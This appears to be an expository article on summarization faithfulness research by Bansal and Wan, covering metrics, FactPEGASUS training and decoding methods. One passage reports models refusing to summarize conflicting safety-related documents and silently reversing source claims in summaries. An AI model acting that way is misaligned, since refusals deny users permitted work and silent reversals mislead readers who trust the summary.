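# Mohit Bansal and David Wan on faithfulness and factual consistency in summarization

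## What a faithful summary is and how faithfulness is measured

In automatic summarization, a computer program produces a short version of a longer text. A summary is faithful when its source supports everything in it. Researchers call unsupported content a hallucination, and summarizers built on neural networks write fluently but hallucinate often. Mohit Bansal, a professor at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, and his doctoral student David Wan have worked on the problem since 2022.

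Wan came to Chapel Hill from Columbia University, where Kathleen McKeown advised him. The ACL Anthology, the field's archive of conference papers, lists his joint work with Bansal. Two papers from 2022 have only Wan and Bansal as authors. One introduced FactPEGASUS, a way of training a summarizer, and the other introduced CLIPBERTScore, a metric for summaries of text with images. In 2023 they published a study of summaries copied from the source and a paper on decoding, the procedure that turns a model's word probabilities into text. ACUEval, a metric that relies on a large language model, followed in 2024. Their 2025 papers deal with long documents and with groups of models that correct summaries together. Their 2026 papers include one on catching an unsupported claim before the sentence is finished and one on finding which program in a chain of research agents introduced an error.

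### Faithful and true

A summary is faithful if its source supports what it says, even if the source is wrong. Suppose an article says the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1931, when it opened in 1932. A summary that repeats the 1931 date is faithful, although the date is wrong. A summary that leaves out the date and adds that trains cross the bridge is unfaithful if the article never mentions trains, even though they do cross it. The metrics that Bansal and Wan use compare a summary with its source, so at best they measure faithfulness, and a summary with a perfect score can still contain many false statements.

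In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) distinguished intrinsic hallucinations, which misuse something in the source, from extrinsic ones, which add something that is not there. One of their articles reports that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. One system wrote of "former London mayor Sadiq Khan". The article mentions both Khan and the mayoralty but does not describe Khan as a former mayor, so the error is intrinsic. Another system wrote "Nigel Goldsmith", which is extrinsic because no Nigel appears in the article. The journalist's own summary gave the year as 2016, which is also an extrinsic hallucination because the article does not include the year, even though it is correct.

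Maynez and colleagues argued that a summarizer may add background knowledge, provided the result is true. This seems right for a sports report or a lay account of a research paper. But more than 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations they found were wrong, so banning all additions would have removed very little of value from the summaries that models produced in 2020.

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) criticizes benchmarks that are meant to measure whether an answer is true but instead measure whether a reference supports it. The study looked at question answering, where an automatic judge often labels each answer as hallucinated or not by comparing it with a short reference answer. A person labeled 900 answers for truth and accepted roughly 500. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 flagged 381 of the accepted answers when the prompt asked for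 support from the reference, but 76 when the prompt counted only contradictions and false claims. Claude Opus 4.7 was less sensitive to the change of prompt, going from 84 false alarms to 54. Many false alarms were correct answers that included an extra detail, and removing such details from a set of answers lowered the false-alarm rate from 52.9% to 23.2%. The study acknowledges that faithfulness is often the right target in summarization.

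Summarizers can also fail in the opposite direction, by not repeating a source's claims when they are wrong. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, wrote pairs of documents that were identical except for the central claim, which either agreed or conflicted with what a model had learned. Claude Sonnet 4.6 summarized 99% of the agreeing documents faithfully, but only 66.7% of the conflicting ones. Part of that gap comes from refusals. On safety-related material, Claude Sonnet declined to summarize 46.6% of the conflicting documents and silently reported the opposite of the source in only 1.3%. One version of the open model Tulu 3 silently reversed the claim in 46.9%. Readers can see a refusal, but they have to check the source to detect a silent reversal.

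### Two datasets, and why ROUGE misleads

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Pre-training is the first round of training, on large amounts of general text. Fine-tuning is a shorter, later round on examples of one task, here documents paired with human-written reference summaries.

Most of the work up to 2024 uses two collections of such pairs. CNN/DailyMail has about 312,000 news articles, and its reference summaries are the story highlights, usually several sentences long. XSum has 226,711 BBC articles, each summarized by the one-sentence introduction that a journalist wrote to go above it. These introductions often include details, such as a year or a first name, that the rest of the article never repeats. Maynez and colleagues found hallucinations in more than 70% of the single-sentence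 summaries they studied. Journalists had written a fifth of all the summaries in that study.

A model fine-tuned on XSum therefore learns to add unsupported detail, and ROUGE, the usual score, favours this because it counts word overlap with the reference summary. If the reference contains a year that the article lacks, a model that guesses the year scores higher than one that leaves it out. In *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that steering decoding toward faithful text on XSum cut the rate of detected errors from 63.5% to 50.0% but also lowered ROUGE-L, a variant based on the longest shared sequence of words, from 37.1 to 35.3.

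### Five metrics and one bad summary

An invented document reads, "Ferries ran again on Monday after a three-week strike. Mayor Ana Ruiz thanked the crews. Union leader Tom Hale called the pay offer too low." A flawed summary of it reads, "Ferries ran again on Monday after a three-week strike over pensions. Mayor Tom Hale called the pay offer too low." The mention of pensions is an extrinsic hallucination, and calling Tom Hale the mayor is an intrinsic one.

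FactCC is a trained classifier that takes the document and one summary sentence and labels the sentence consistent or inconsistent. Both sentences here should be labeled inconsistent, but the label wouldn't show which words are wrong. FactCC was trained on sentences that a program had corrupted, for example by swapping one name for another, so it has a fair chance of catching "Mayor Tom Hale" and probably a worse chance of catching "over pensions". Luo, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Intractability to Synthesize Factual Inconsistencies in Summarization*, found that methods for making such artificial errors may fail to produce whole classes of real ones, including mistakes about what a pronoun refers to.

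DAE checks smaller pieces of the summary. A parser breaks the summary into grammatical links between pairs of words, and an entailment model (a model that judges whether one text supports another) checks each link against the document. The link between "strike" and "pensions" should fail, and so should the one between "Mayor" and "Hale", which locates both errors. In the version that Wan and colleagues report for their decoding work, a sentence counts as an error if any of its links fails, so one wrong judgment is enough to mislabel a correct sentence. DAE also misses errors in how two sentences relate, because each link lies within a single sentence.

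BS-Fact involves no judgment of support at all. A language model turns every token of the summary and of the source into a vector that reflects its meaning in context. Each summary token then pairs with its most similar source token, and the score is the average similarity. For summary tokens s₁ … sₘ and source tokens d₁ … dₙ:

BS-Fact = (1/m) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(sᵢ, dⱼ)

"Mayor", "Tom" and "Hale" are all in the document, so each has a close match, and "pensions" is fairly similar to "pay". Context lowers the similarities a little, since "Mayor" is now next to the wrong name, but the bad summary would still score well. The scores also fall in a narrow range. On XSum, BS-Fact rose only from 88.6 with random sampling to 90.8 with guided beam search, while DAE's error rate fell from 76% to 50%.

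QuestEval generates questions from the document or the summary, answers them from both texts, and compares the answers. Suppose the summary names Tom Hale as mayor, but the document names Ana Ruiz. The question "Who is the mayor?" reveals the error, but "Who called the pay offer too low?" doesn't if the answer in both texts is Tom Hale. Whether QuestEval detects an error therefore depends on which questions it generates. Because some questions come from the document, QuestEval also lowers a summary's score for omissions, which are a different fault from hallucinations.

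Bansal and Wan's 2025 papers use MiniCheck, a newer entailment model that is smaller and cheaper than the large language model whose verdicts it was distilled from. MiniCheck checks each summary sentence against chunks of the source and keeps the highest support score. The ferry story fits in one chunk, and both summary sentences should fail. Chunking becomes a problem in a long source, because a sentence that correctly combines facts from two distant passages may not be fully supported by any single chunk.

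How well do the scores match what people think? FRANK, a benchmark that Pagnoni and colleagues published in 2021, contains human judgments of machine-written summaries from both datasets. The appendix of the decoding paper gives these Pearson correlations for the four older metrics, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none:

| Metric | Both datasets | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
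| FactCC | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| DAE | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| BS-Fact | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| QuestEval | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.16 |

These correlations are low. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which is 9% for BS-Fact and about 3% for DAE. The estimates are also shaky. The XSum correlations for FactCC and DAE are not statistically distinguishable from zero, yet DAE has the highest rank correlation of the four metrics on XSum, at 0.33.

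A correlation of 0.2 or 0.3 may be enough to compare two systems over thousands of summaries, if the metric makes similar mistakes on both, but it is far too weak to establish that a single summary is faithful. With a correlation this low, a method can also raise a metric without any improvement that a person would notice, especially if the method was tuned on that metric. Wan and colleagues reached 0.37 with a weighted combination of all four metrics, which is still weak. Their human ratings of the same summaries deserve more weight than any of the automatic scores.

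### Copying is no guarantee

An extractive summary consists of sentences copied from the source, while an abstractive one uses new words. Extractive summaries can be unfaithful, even though a copied sentence can't contain an invented name. In *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) examined 1,600 summaries that 16 extractive systems produced from 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. Four annotators spent about three months on them and found at least one of five types of faithfulness problem in 484, or 30.3%.

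One article in the set describes rubbish on Mount Everest. It begins by saying that most climbers never reach the summit. They do leave their trash, though, and "that's why" an Indian army team plans to carry some of it down. One system kept the opening sentence and the army team but dropped the sentence about trash, so "that's why" refers to the climbers' failure to reach the top. Zhang and colleagues call this incorrect coreference, and it occurred in 63 summaries. Another system opened its summary with "That's why", which had nothing to refer to. This is incomplete coreference (247 summaries). The same system joined two fragments so that more than 200 climbers seemed to have died cleaning up trash, when they had died trying to climb the peak. This is incorrect discourse (18). A third summary began with "But" and gave nothing to contrast with, which is incomplete discourse (171). The fifth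 type, other misleading information, covers selections that mislead in other ways (79).

Of the problems counted in the 30%, only incorrect coreference and incorrect discourse produce a summary that the source fails to support, and together they account for at most 81 summaries, about 5%. The rest are ambiguous or slanted, and Zhang and colleagues call the whole set "broad" unfaithfulness. They also note that in an earlier count on CNN/DailyMail, about 42% of abstractive summaries were unfaithful, so copying does help. Taking the first three sentences of the article caused the fewest problems of any system, and the two systems that chose their extracts to maximize ROUGE caused the most.

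Existing metrics correlated weakly with the annotators' overall count of problems, at 0.05 for DAE, 0.11 for FactCC, 0.17 for QuestEval and 0.37 for BS-Fact. FactCC and DAE do poorly because they check one sentence or one link between words at a time, and every copied sentence appears word for word in the source. The paper's own metric, ExtEval, checks for dangling references, broken connections and shifts in sentiment, and reached 0.54. It scored higher partly because it targets the same categories that the annotators were labelling. It still caught only 28 of 60 incorrect coreferences.

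### Language models as judges

A researcher can now measure faithfulness without training a classifier, by giving a large language model the source and the summary and asking for a grade. Wan, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *ACUEVAL*, found two weaknesses in such grades. A single number doesn't show where the error is, and a model tends to favour text from models like itself.

ACUEval first has a language model break the summary into atomic content units, the smallest facts that someone could check, without access to the source. The model then answers yes or no to whether each unit is consistent with the source. The score is the average probability of "yes". The ferry summary yields about five units: ferries ran again on Monday, the strike lasted three weeks, it was over pensions, Tom Hale is the mayor, and Tom Hale called the pay offer too low. The third and fourth units fail, so the score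 is somewhere near 0.6, and the user has a list of what to fix. In the paper's own example, a summary places approved oil and gas drilling on Anglesey. The unit "the location is on Anglesey" fails, and a revision changes the location to St Nicholas, which matches the source.

The test used balanced accuracy, the average of a metric's accuracy on faithful and on unfaithful summaries, so random guessing scores 50%. On summaries written by language models, ACUEval reached 89.5% for CNN/DailyMail and 78.4% for XSum. QuestEval, from 2021, was only three points behind on each. When the same language model was asked for a single grade, it scored 77.0% and 62.8%, so the gain came from splitting each summary into facts. The single grades also ranked GPT-3.5's summaries above human ones even where annotators had preferred the human ones, and ACUEval mostly did not do this. ACUEval is slower because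 it makes one query per fact. Checking all the facts in one query lowered the CNN/DailyMail figure to 73.7%.

Summaries of long sources turned out to be much harder to judge than summaries of news articles, which are short. Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, pooled eight collections of long-document summaries with human labels. The best judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o given the whole source, averaged 64.1% accuracy. MiniCheck, given one document or section at a time, came close at 63.3%. GPT-4o's judgments also depended on the order of the source documents. Rearranging them changed its accuracy by 7.8 points on a set of news stories whose original order was random and so should not have mattered.

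Position also affected the summaries. On four of six datasets, they were less faithful to documents in the middle of the input. The researchers used MiniCheck to score each summary sentence against every document and assigned the sentence to the document with the highest score, so that a document the summary barely used would not count as unfaithfully summarized. Position bias in MiniCheck can't explain the dip, since it was given only one document at a time, but its 63% accuracy makes the result less certain. Some models didn't follow the pattern, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, which did better on the middle documents. All the models date from 2024 or earlier. Telling GPT-4o to focus on the beginning or the end improved faithfulness there, but summarizing the documents separately and merging the results reduced it.

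Newer detectors still make many errors. In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) had experts label summaries by ten models and found that most detectors had near 50% accuracy. They chose summaries on which popular detectors disagreed, which made low accuracy likely, but those are also the cases where a user most needs an answer.

### How often current summaries are unfaithful

In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) tested five models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on summarizing very long texts, research papers, groups of news stories, video presentations and European Union law. Four automatic methods broke each summary into claims and checked them against the source alone. The source supported between 72% and 80% of the claims, depending on the model and the dataset.

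That figure is probably higher than the real error rate. Human-written summaries scored only 80% to 85% on four of the five datasets, and it seems unlikely that people invented one claim in six, so some of the shortfall must come from the checkers' mistakes. The choice of documents matters at least as much. In 2024 ACUEval gave the much older GPT-4 a score of 99.5% on a public hallucination leaderboard. A model's hallucination rate therefore depends on both the documents and the checker.

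The fifth dataset consists of research papers with summaries for a general audience. Its human-written summaries scored 69%, and all five models scored higher. The human writers had explained the science with background knowledge that wasn't in the papers. When Liu and colleagues let the checkers consult the web as well as the source, the human score rose to about its level on the other datasets.

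## Training a summarizer to stay with its source: FactPEGASUS

A summarizer can learn to add unsupported details from general text during pre-training or from flawed reference summaries during fine-tuning. Wan and Bansal (2022) changed both stages in *FACTPEGASUS*. Most of their gain on XSum came from removing unsupported names, dates and numbers from the reference summaries before fine-tuning on them.

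### Choosing which sentence to hide

FactPEGASUS builds on PEGASUS, an earlier summarizer by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2019), who wanted a pre-training task that resembles summarization but needs no human-written summaries. They replaced whole sentences in web pages and news articles with placeholders called mask tokens, then trained the model to write the missing sentences from the remaining text. They chose the sentences with the highest ROUGE-1, here the overlap in single words between a sentence and the rest of the document, because a sentence that shares many words with the others can serve as a rough summary of them. This produced better summarizers than hiding random sentences or the first few. With only 1,000 fine-tuning examples per dataset, the largest model beat the previous best results on six datasets.

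Word overlap doesn't guarantee support, though. Wan and Bansal give the example of a document about a fire in Seattle in which one sentence, C, is about a fire in Denver. C has the highest overlap, so PEGASUS hides it. The model then has to write "Denver" from a text that never mentions Denver, and it can only guess. FactPEGASUS therefore adds a second term to the score of each sentence xᵢ in a document D:

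score(xᵢ) = ROUGE-1(xᵢ, rest of D) + FactCC(xᵢ, rest of D)

FactCC, the trained consistency classifier, outputs 1 if the rest of the document supports the sentence and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that sentence A, about Seattle, has a ROUGE-1 score of 0.40 and sentence C has 0.45. ROUGE alone would pick C. Adding FactCC's output gives totals of 1.40 for A and 0.45 for C, so the program hides A. Since ROUGE runs from 0 to 1, FactCC in effect filters the sentences, and ROUGE ranks those that pass.

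To save computing time, the program runs FactCC on only the five sentences with the highest ROUGE. It also hides one sentence per document instead of 30% of the text, because a longer target is more likely to include something unsupported. FactPEGASUS is small, with 175 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) compared with 568 million for the largest PEGASUS. No small PEGASUS was publicly available, so Wan and Bansal trained one as a baseline, using the original selection rule.

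### Cleaning the reference summaries

Fine-tuning on flawed references can undo what pre-training achieved. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) introduced the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that a model's training rewards. When they asked OpenAI's GPT-3 what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. A model that imitates human writing well will repeat that superstition. GPT-3 also got 1241 × 123 wrong, but that was not an imitative falsehood, because the error came from a failure to learn multiplication.

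Wan and Bansal use the term for hallucinations that a summarizer learns from flawed references such as XSum's. The term fits loosely here, because much of what the journalists added was probably true. But a model that learns to add names has to guess them when summarizing a new article. One XSum test article quotes a Scottish rugby player and gives only his surname, Laidlaw. The reference calls him "Captain Greg Laidlaw". Four other models that Wan and Bansal fine-tuned gave his first name as Greig, Steve, Mark and Gordon. FactPEGASUS wrote "Scotland captain Laidlaw". The article doesn't call him captain either, but the word is correct.

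FactPEGASUS deals with this through its corrector, which edits the reference summaries before fine-tuning. Standard language software finds the names, dates and numbers in the document and in its reference summary. If one in the summary matches nothing in the document, the corrector treats it as a hallucination. In the paper's example, the reference reads, "Former Arsenal midfielder Mikel Arteta has taken up a coaching role at Manchester City." The document is about the same footballer, but it calls him only Arteta and never mentions Manchester City.

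Wan and Bansal tried three versions of the corrector. "Replace" swaps an unmatched name for a shorter form found in the document, so "Mikel Arteta" becomes "Arteta", but "Manchester City" stays because the document has no shorter form of it. "Remove" deletes both names and the "at" before the club, so the sentence no longer identifies the midfielder. "Combined" replaces what it can and deletes the rest, which gives "Former Arsenal midfielder Arteta has taken up a coaching role."

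Deletion can damage a sentence. The headline "cuba urges eu to drop its common position" became "cuba urges to drop its common position". In a how-to article about stalkers, "Call 911 if you think you are in danger" lost the "911". The corrector also misses any hallucination that isn't a name, date or number. It would leave the flawed ferry summary from the previous section unchanged, because "pensions" isn't a name and "Tom Hale" appears in the document.

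On XSum, "remove" changed 152,716 of the 204,045 training summaries, so discarding those summaries instead would have left only a quarter of the data. *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* (2022) describes a similar approach for hospital discharge summaries, in which a model is trained to rewrite unsupported reference sentences. Summarizers trained on the rewritten references were more faithful, informative and fluent than those trained on the original references or on a filtered set.

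### The contrastor and the connector

The contrastor trains the model to distinguish faithful summaries from flawed ones. It makes five flawed copies of the corrected reference, each with a name, date or number swapped for another of the same kind. Replacements from the same document imitate intrinsic hallucinations, as in "Former Arsenal midfielder Manuel Pellegrini has taken up a coaching role", while those from elsewhere in the training data, such as "Wenger", imitate extrinsic ones.

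The network turns the document and each summary into vectors, and training lowers this loss:

ℓ = −log [ exp(sim(z_D, z_S)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(z_D, z_Sⱼ)/τ) ]

Here z_D is the vector of the document, which each summary is compared with, and z_S is the vector of the correct summary. The function sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The denominator sums over the correct summary and the five flawed ones, so the fraction is the correct summary's share of the total. The loss approaches zero as that share approaches 1. Dividing by the temperature τ, which is 0.05, magnifies small differences in similarity.

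In an invented example, if the correct summary has a similarity of 0.80 to the document and each flawed one has 0.75, the correct summary's share is 35% and the loss is 1.04. If training lowers the flawed summaries' similarity to 0.60, the share rises to 92% and the loss falls to 0.09. The formula is called NT-Xent, for normalized temperature-scaled cross entropy. The name comes from *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020), which used the formula on images. Wan and Bansal multiply this loss by 5 and add it to the usual loss for predicting the reference summary word by word.

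*CLIFF* (Cao and Wang, 2021) had already trained summarizers on flawed summaries, but it compared summaries only with one another, pulling the vectors of a reference summary and its paraphrase together and pushing those of flawed summaries away. Wan and Bansal instead compare each summary with the document, because faithfulness is a relation between the two. Their reasoning is sensible, but they didn't test both comparisons on the same model to see whether the choice matters.

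The connector inserts a mask token into each document in the summarization dataset. These documents have none of their own, whereas the input during pre-training always contains one where the missing sentence belongs. Wan and Bansal tried six positions for the token, and the start of the document worked best. On XSum, that position gave a ROUGE-L of 25.4 before any fine-tuning, compared with 18.0 for a position one sentence later. This is probably because XSum's reference summaries were originally the opening sentences of their articles.

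### Results on three datasets

The main comparison is with BART-base, a general-purpose pre-trained model with 139 million parameters. Wan and Bansal also fine-tuned BART-base with two earlier methods for improving faithfulness, CLIFF and a method from *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (Goyal and Durrett, 2021). The latter used DAE to find unsupported words in the reference summaries and left them out of the training loss, so the model wasn't trained to predict them.

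The table gives the XSum results. Token error and sentence error are the percentages of words and sentences that DAE rejects. The last two columns show human ratings of 100 summaries per system, from three crowd workers per document.

| System | ROUGE-L | Token error | Sentence error | FactCC | Rated factual | Rated informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | 33.78 | 12.38 | 60.70 | 23.99 | 24.67 | 61.33 |
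| Small PEGASUS | 33.17 | 12.33 | 60.01 | 24.14 | 27.33 | 58.33 |
| CLIFF | 31.40 | 10.36 | 53.14 | 23.77 | 29.33 | 62.99 |
| DAE-trained | 31.78 | 4.79 | 35.52 | 25.43 | 31.99 | 61.66 |
| FactPEGASUS | 31.17 | 6.07 | 38.66 | 34.32 | 39.66 | 58.67 |

FactPEGASUS halves BART-base's token error and cuts its sentence error by more than a third. It loses 2.6 points of ROUGE-L, but some loss is unavoidable because XSum's references are flawed. Human raters significantly favoured FactPEGASUS over BART-base, the small PEGASUS and CLIFF. Its lead over the DAE-trained model is not quite significant (p = 0.055). The differences in informativeness aren't significant either, but a small loss could easily go undetected in a sample of 100 documents.

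The raters still accepted only about 40% of FactPEGASUS's summaries. The ratings may be too harsh on all five systems, because the raters saw only the document sentences most similar to the summaries. If the supporting sentence was missing, a correct claim would have looked unsupported.

The other two datasets show much smaller gains. On WikiHow, which pairs how-to articles with lists of their steps, BART-base already scored 99.09 on FactCC, so FactPEGASUS's rise to 99.41 means little. DAE rejected 45.77% of BART-base's sentences there and 42.40% of FactPEGASUS's, so at least one of the two metrics must be badly wrong on this dataset. On Gigaword, where the task is to write a headline from an article's first sentence, FactPEGASUS had a DAE token error of 2.30, against 2.29 for BART-base, and a sentence error of 19.32. CLIFF did better on both measures, with 1.72 and 18.45.

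### Where the gain comes from

Wan and Bansal also fine-tuned the model with its parts added separately and in combination. With the new pre-training alone, sentence error on XSum was 59.30, slightly below the small PEGASUS's 60.01. Adding the combined corrector lowered it to 38.96, while the better version of the contrastor, without the corrector, lowered it only to 57.61. Using the corrector and contrastor together gave 38.92, and adding the connector gave the final 38.66. Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences of a few tenths may be noise.

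Most of the corrector's benefit comes from deleting details that have no counterpart in the document. "Replace" alone left sentence error at 55.05, while "remove" lowered it to 39.89. An even more aggressive corrector improved sentence error by 59%, but Wan and Bansal decided against it because it can make summaries less informative.

On WikiHow, by contrast, the combined corrector barely changed the error (46.84 before, 46.86 after). How-to articles contain few names, so the corrector has less to fix. Adding the contrastor lowered the error to 44.59, and adding the connector lowered it further to 42.40.

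The new pre-training does help before fine-tuning. With a mask token in the input and no XSum training, the model had a sentence error of 38.88%, against 43.62% for the small PEGASUS. Ordinary fine-tuning on XSum then raised the error to about 60% for both models and shrank the gap between them from 4.7 points to 0.7. The gap is also 0.7 points when both models get all three fine-tuning parts. Someone who already has a PEGASUS model could therefore clean the references, skip the new pre-training, which took 90 hours, and lose very little on XSum.

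Only ten uncorrected examples were enough for both the small PEGASUS and the model with the new pre-training to start becoming less faithful. With the corrector and contrastor, the error fell as examples were added, reaching 32.97 at 1,000. It was higher, at 38.66, after training on the full dataset, so even corrected XSum data seems to reduce faithfulness somewhat in large amounts. However, ROUGE-L was only 27.03 at 1,000 examples, compared with 31.17 on the full dataset.

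In *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models*, Goyal, Xu and colleagues (2021) had seen a similar decline in larger models. On XSum, errors became more common as fine-tuning went on, though the researchers had expected them to become rarer. The models learned supported words early and hallucinated ones late. In a story about a suspect package at a politician's office, "package" soon had a high probability, but "Party", which the article didn't support, became more probable only later. When Wan and Bansal measured sentence error at every tenth of fine-tuning, it rose by 8 points for BART-base and by 4.8 for FactPEGASUS, so their method slows the decline but doesn't stop it.

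Newer language models can also become less faithful during training, but for a different reason. Zahraei and colleagues traced the silent reversals they found to post-training, the later stage that makes a model more useful and safer. Cleaner reference summaries therefore probably wouldn't prevent these reversals.

Training data may have problems other than unsupported references. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compared how many false statements a model made after fine-tuning on different kinds of text. The model made fewer after training on text it had generated and rated as factual than after training on verified factual text. The study measured truth, not support from a source, but it suggests that correct text can be a poor choice for training if its facts are unfamiliar to the model.

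### Training and testing with FactCC

The rise in FactCC score from 23.99 to 34.32 is weak evidence that FactPEGASUS is more faithful. FactCC also helps choose the pre-training data, so the model might have learned to write the kind of sentence that FactCC accepts. FactCC is also unreliable on XSum. Goyal and Durrett trained classifiers on artificial errors like FactCC's and tested them on 500 XSum summaries with human labels. The classifiers scored between 51% and 54%, where guessing would give 50%.

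In *Improving Factuality of Abstractive Summarization without Sacrificing Summary Quality*, Dixit, Wang and Chen (2023) criticized FactPEGASUS for lowering ROUGE-L and trained a larger PEGASUS to prefer summaries that score well on both FactCC and ROUGE. On XSum, ROUGE-L held steady and FactCC rose from 24.33 to 30.48, but DAE error, another factuality metric, fell only slightly, from 0.426 to 0.417.

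FactPEGASUS did much better than that on DAE, which wasn't used in its training. A version of DAE trained on human labels reached 78.7% in Goyal and Durrett's XSum test, so it deserves more trust than FactCC. It's still imperfect, and training on it causes the same problem. The DAE-trained model has the lowest DAE errors in the table, but the raters accepted more of FactPEGASUS's summaries. The human ratings are the best evidence that FactPEGASUS improves faithfulness, but they cover only XSum.

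### Is it just copying?

A model can also become more faithful by copying more of its source. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, found that models score higher on both FactCC and DAE when they copy more. To separate copying from real improvement, they measured coverage, the percentage of a summary's words that come from the source. They sorted Gigaword's training examples into four groups by coverage, fine-tuned a BART model on each group, and had people rate the summaries of 200 articles. Faithfulness ratings rose from 72% for the model that copied least, which had 50% coverage, to 89% for the one that copied most, which had 87% coverage.

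These four models form a curve showing how faithful a summarizer becomes through copying alone. A method that improves faithfulness in some other way should lie above it. The DAE-trained model had 78% coverage and a rating of 86%, slightly below the curve, so copying could account for all of its gain over ordinary fine-tuning. Wan and Bansal repeated the test with the same articles and rating form, and FactPEGASUS was above the curve.

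That is good evidence against the copying explanation on Gigaword, but FactPEGASUS barely improved on BART-base's DAE scores there. Its large gain was on XSum, where nobody has drawn the curve. Ladhak and colleagues avoided XSum because of its flawed references.

### Beyond news

Zhu, Lau and Qi (2024), in *Factual Dialogue Summarization via Learning from Large Language Models*, found that FactPEGASUS did badly when fine-tuned to summarize conversations. On SAMSum, a set of messenger-style chats, it scored 0.63 on AlignScore, a consistency metric that runs from 0 to 1. With ordinary fine-tuning, BART-large scored 0.82 and PEGASUS-large 0.81. Those models have two to three times as many parameters, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. Still, a larger model with no special training for faithfulness would have been the better choice for summarizing chats.

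Wan and Bansal wrote that there was still a long way to go in improving factuality and that people should use models like theirs with caution in real-world applications.

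## Generating and revising summaries with an already trained model

FactPEGASUS requires new training. Someone who already has a summarizer can instead change its decoding or have other models correct the finished summary.

### Greedy decoding, beam search and sampling

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so it can miss a more probable sentence that starts with a less probable word. Suppose "The" has a probability of 0.6 and "Ferries" 0.4, but the best next token has a probability of 0.3 after "The" and 0.9 after "Ferries". Greedy decoding starts with "The" and reaches a joint probability of 0.18, while starting with "Ferries" would have given 0.36. Beam search reduces this problem by keeping the k most probable partial texts at each step. Nucleus sampling instead draws each token at random from the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least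 p, which makes the text more varied.

In their 2023 decoding paper, Wan and colleagues compared sampling, greedy decoding and beam search on BART-large (406 million parameters), using k = 10 and p = 0.9. Sampling was the least faithful on both datasets, and beam search was the most faithful on almost every automatic metric. On CNN/DailyMail, DAE found errors in 21.6% of sentences with sampling, 8.2% with greedy decoding and 3.3% with beam search. On XSum the figures were 76.2%, 65.4% and 63.5%. Human judges, however, rated 45.0% of the greedy summaries on XSum free of errors, against 43.5% for beam search, a difference of three summaries out of the 200 rated per method.

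The XSum figures for sampling look odd. The DAE error rate stayed between 75% and 77% whether p was 0.1 or 0.9, but at 0.1 sampling should almost always pick the top token and match greedy decoding, as it did on CNN/DailyMail. Perhaps the setting didn't take effect in those runs. A large PEGASUS model showed the expected pattern on XSum, with 68.3% at p = 0.1 and 76.2% at p = 0.9, so the conclusion that sampling hurts faithfulness still seems right.

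The same holds for newer models. In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) repeated the comparison with AlignScore, here on a scale of 0 to 100. On XSum, a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model scored 86.1 with beam search, 83.6 with greedy decoding and 67.3 with random sampling. But beam search does poorly on open-ended text, and according to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), conversational systems have largely abandoned it. People who ask a chatbot for a summary therefore probably get sampled text, which is more likely to be inconsistent with the source.

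### Ranking the candidates

Beam search with k = 10 produces ten summaries and normally outputs the most probable one, which may not be the most faithful. As Wan and colleagues widened the beam, the best faithfulness score among the candidates rose, while the faithfulness score of the most probable candidate barely changed. They therefore ranked the ten candidates by faithfulness and chose the highest-scoring one.

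To rank them, they combined four metrics, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

score = 0.29 · FactCC − 0.29 · DAE + 1.97 · BS-Fact + 0.94 · QuestEval − 1.91

The weights come from a linear regression on human judgments of faithfulness. DAE has a negative weight because it measures errors. In an invented example, the first candidate has a FactCC of 0, a DAE error of 1, a BS-Fact of 0.89 and a QuestEval of 0.35, which gives 0 − 0.29 + 1.75 + 0.33 − 1.91 = −0.12. The second has 1, 0, 0.90 and 0.40, which gives 0.29 − 0 + 1.77 + 0.38 − 1.91 = 0.53, so it is chosen even if the model gave it a lower probability. BS-Fact has by far the largest weight, but it accounts for only 0.02 of the 0.65 gap because its scores hardly differ between summaries. FactCC and DAE together account for 0.58.

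Combining the metrics helps because ranking by a single metric mostly improves that metric. On XSum, ranking by FactCC alone raised FactCC from 23.0 to 41.9 but left DAE's error rate at 63.5%. Ranking by DAE alone lowered the error rate to 50.8% but left FactCC at 23.3. Ranking by the combined score achieved most of both gains, with a FactCC of 40.1 and an error rate of 51.5%.

Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization*, also worry about overfitting to one metric. They score each candidate summary partly against the source and partly by its agreement with 64 other summaries sampled from the same model. Human evaluators preferred the summaries chosen this way. Agreement should filter out a made-up detail that appears in one sample, but probably not a mistake the model makes nearly every time.

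### Looking ahead

Ranking can't help if all ten candidates are unfaithful. Lookahead, the second method in the decoding paper, intervenes while the model is still writing. For each likely next token, the model writes out the rest of the summary, a metric scores the completed text, and the score counts toward the choice of token:

f(yₜ) = log P(y₁…yₜ | x) + w · max h(y₁…yₜ₊ₗ, x)

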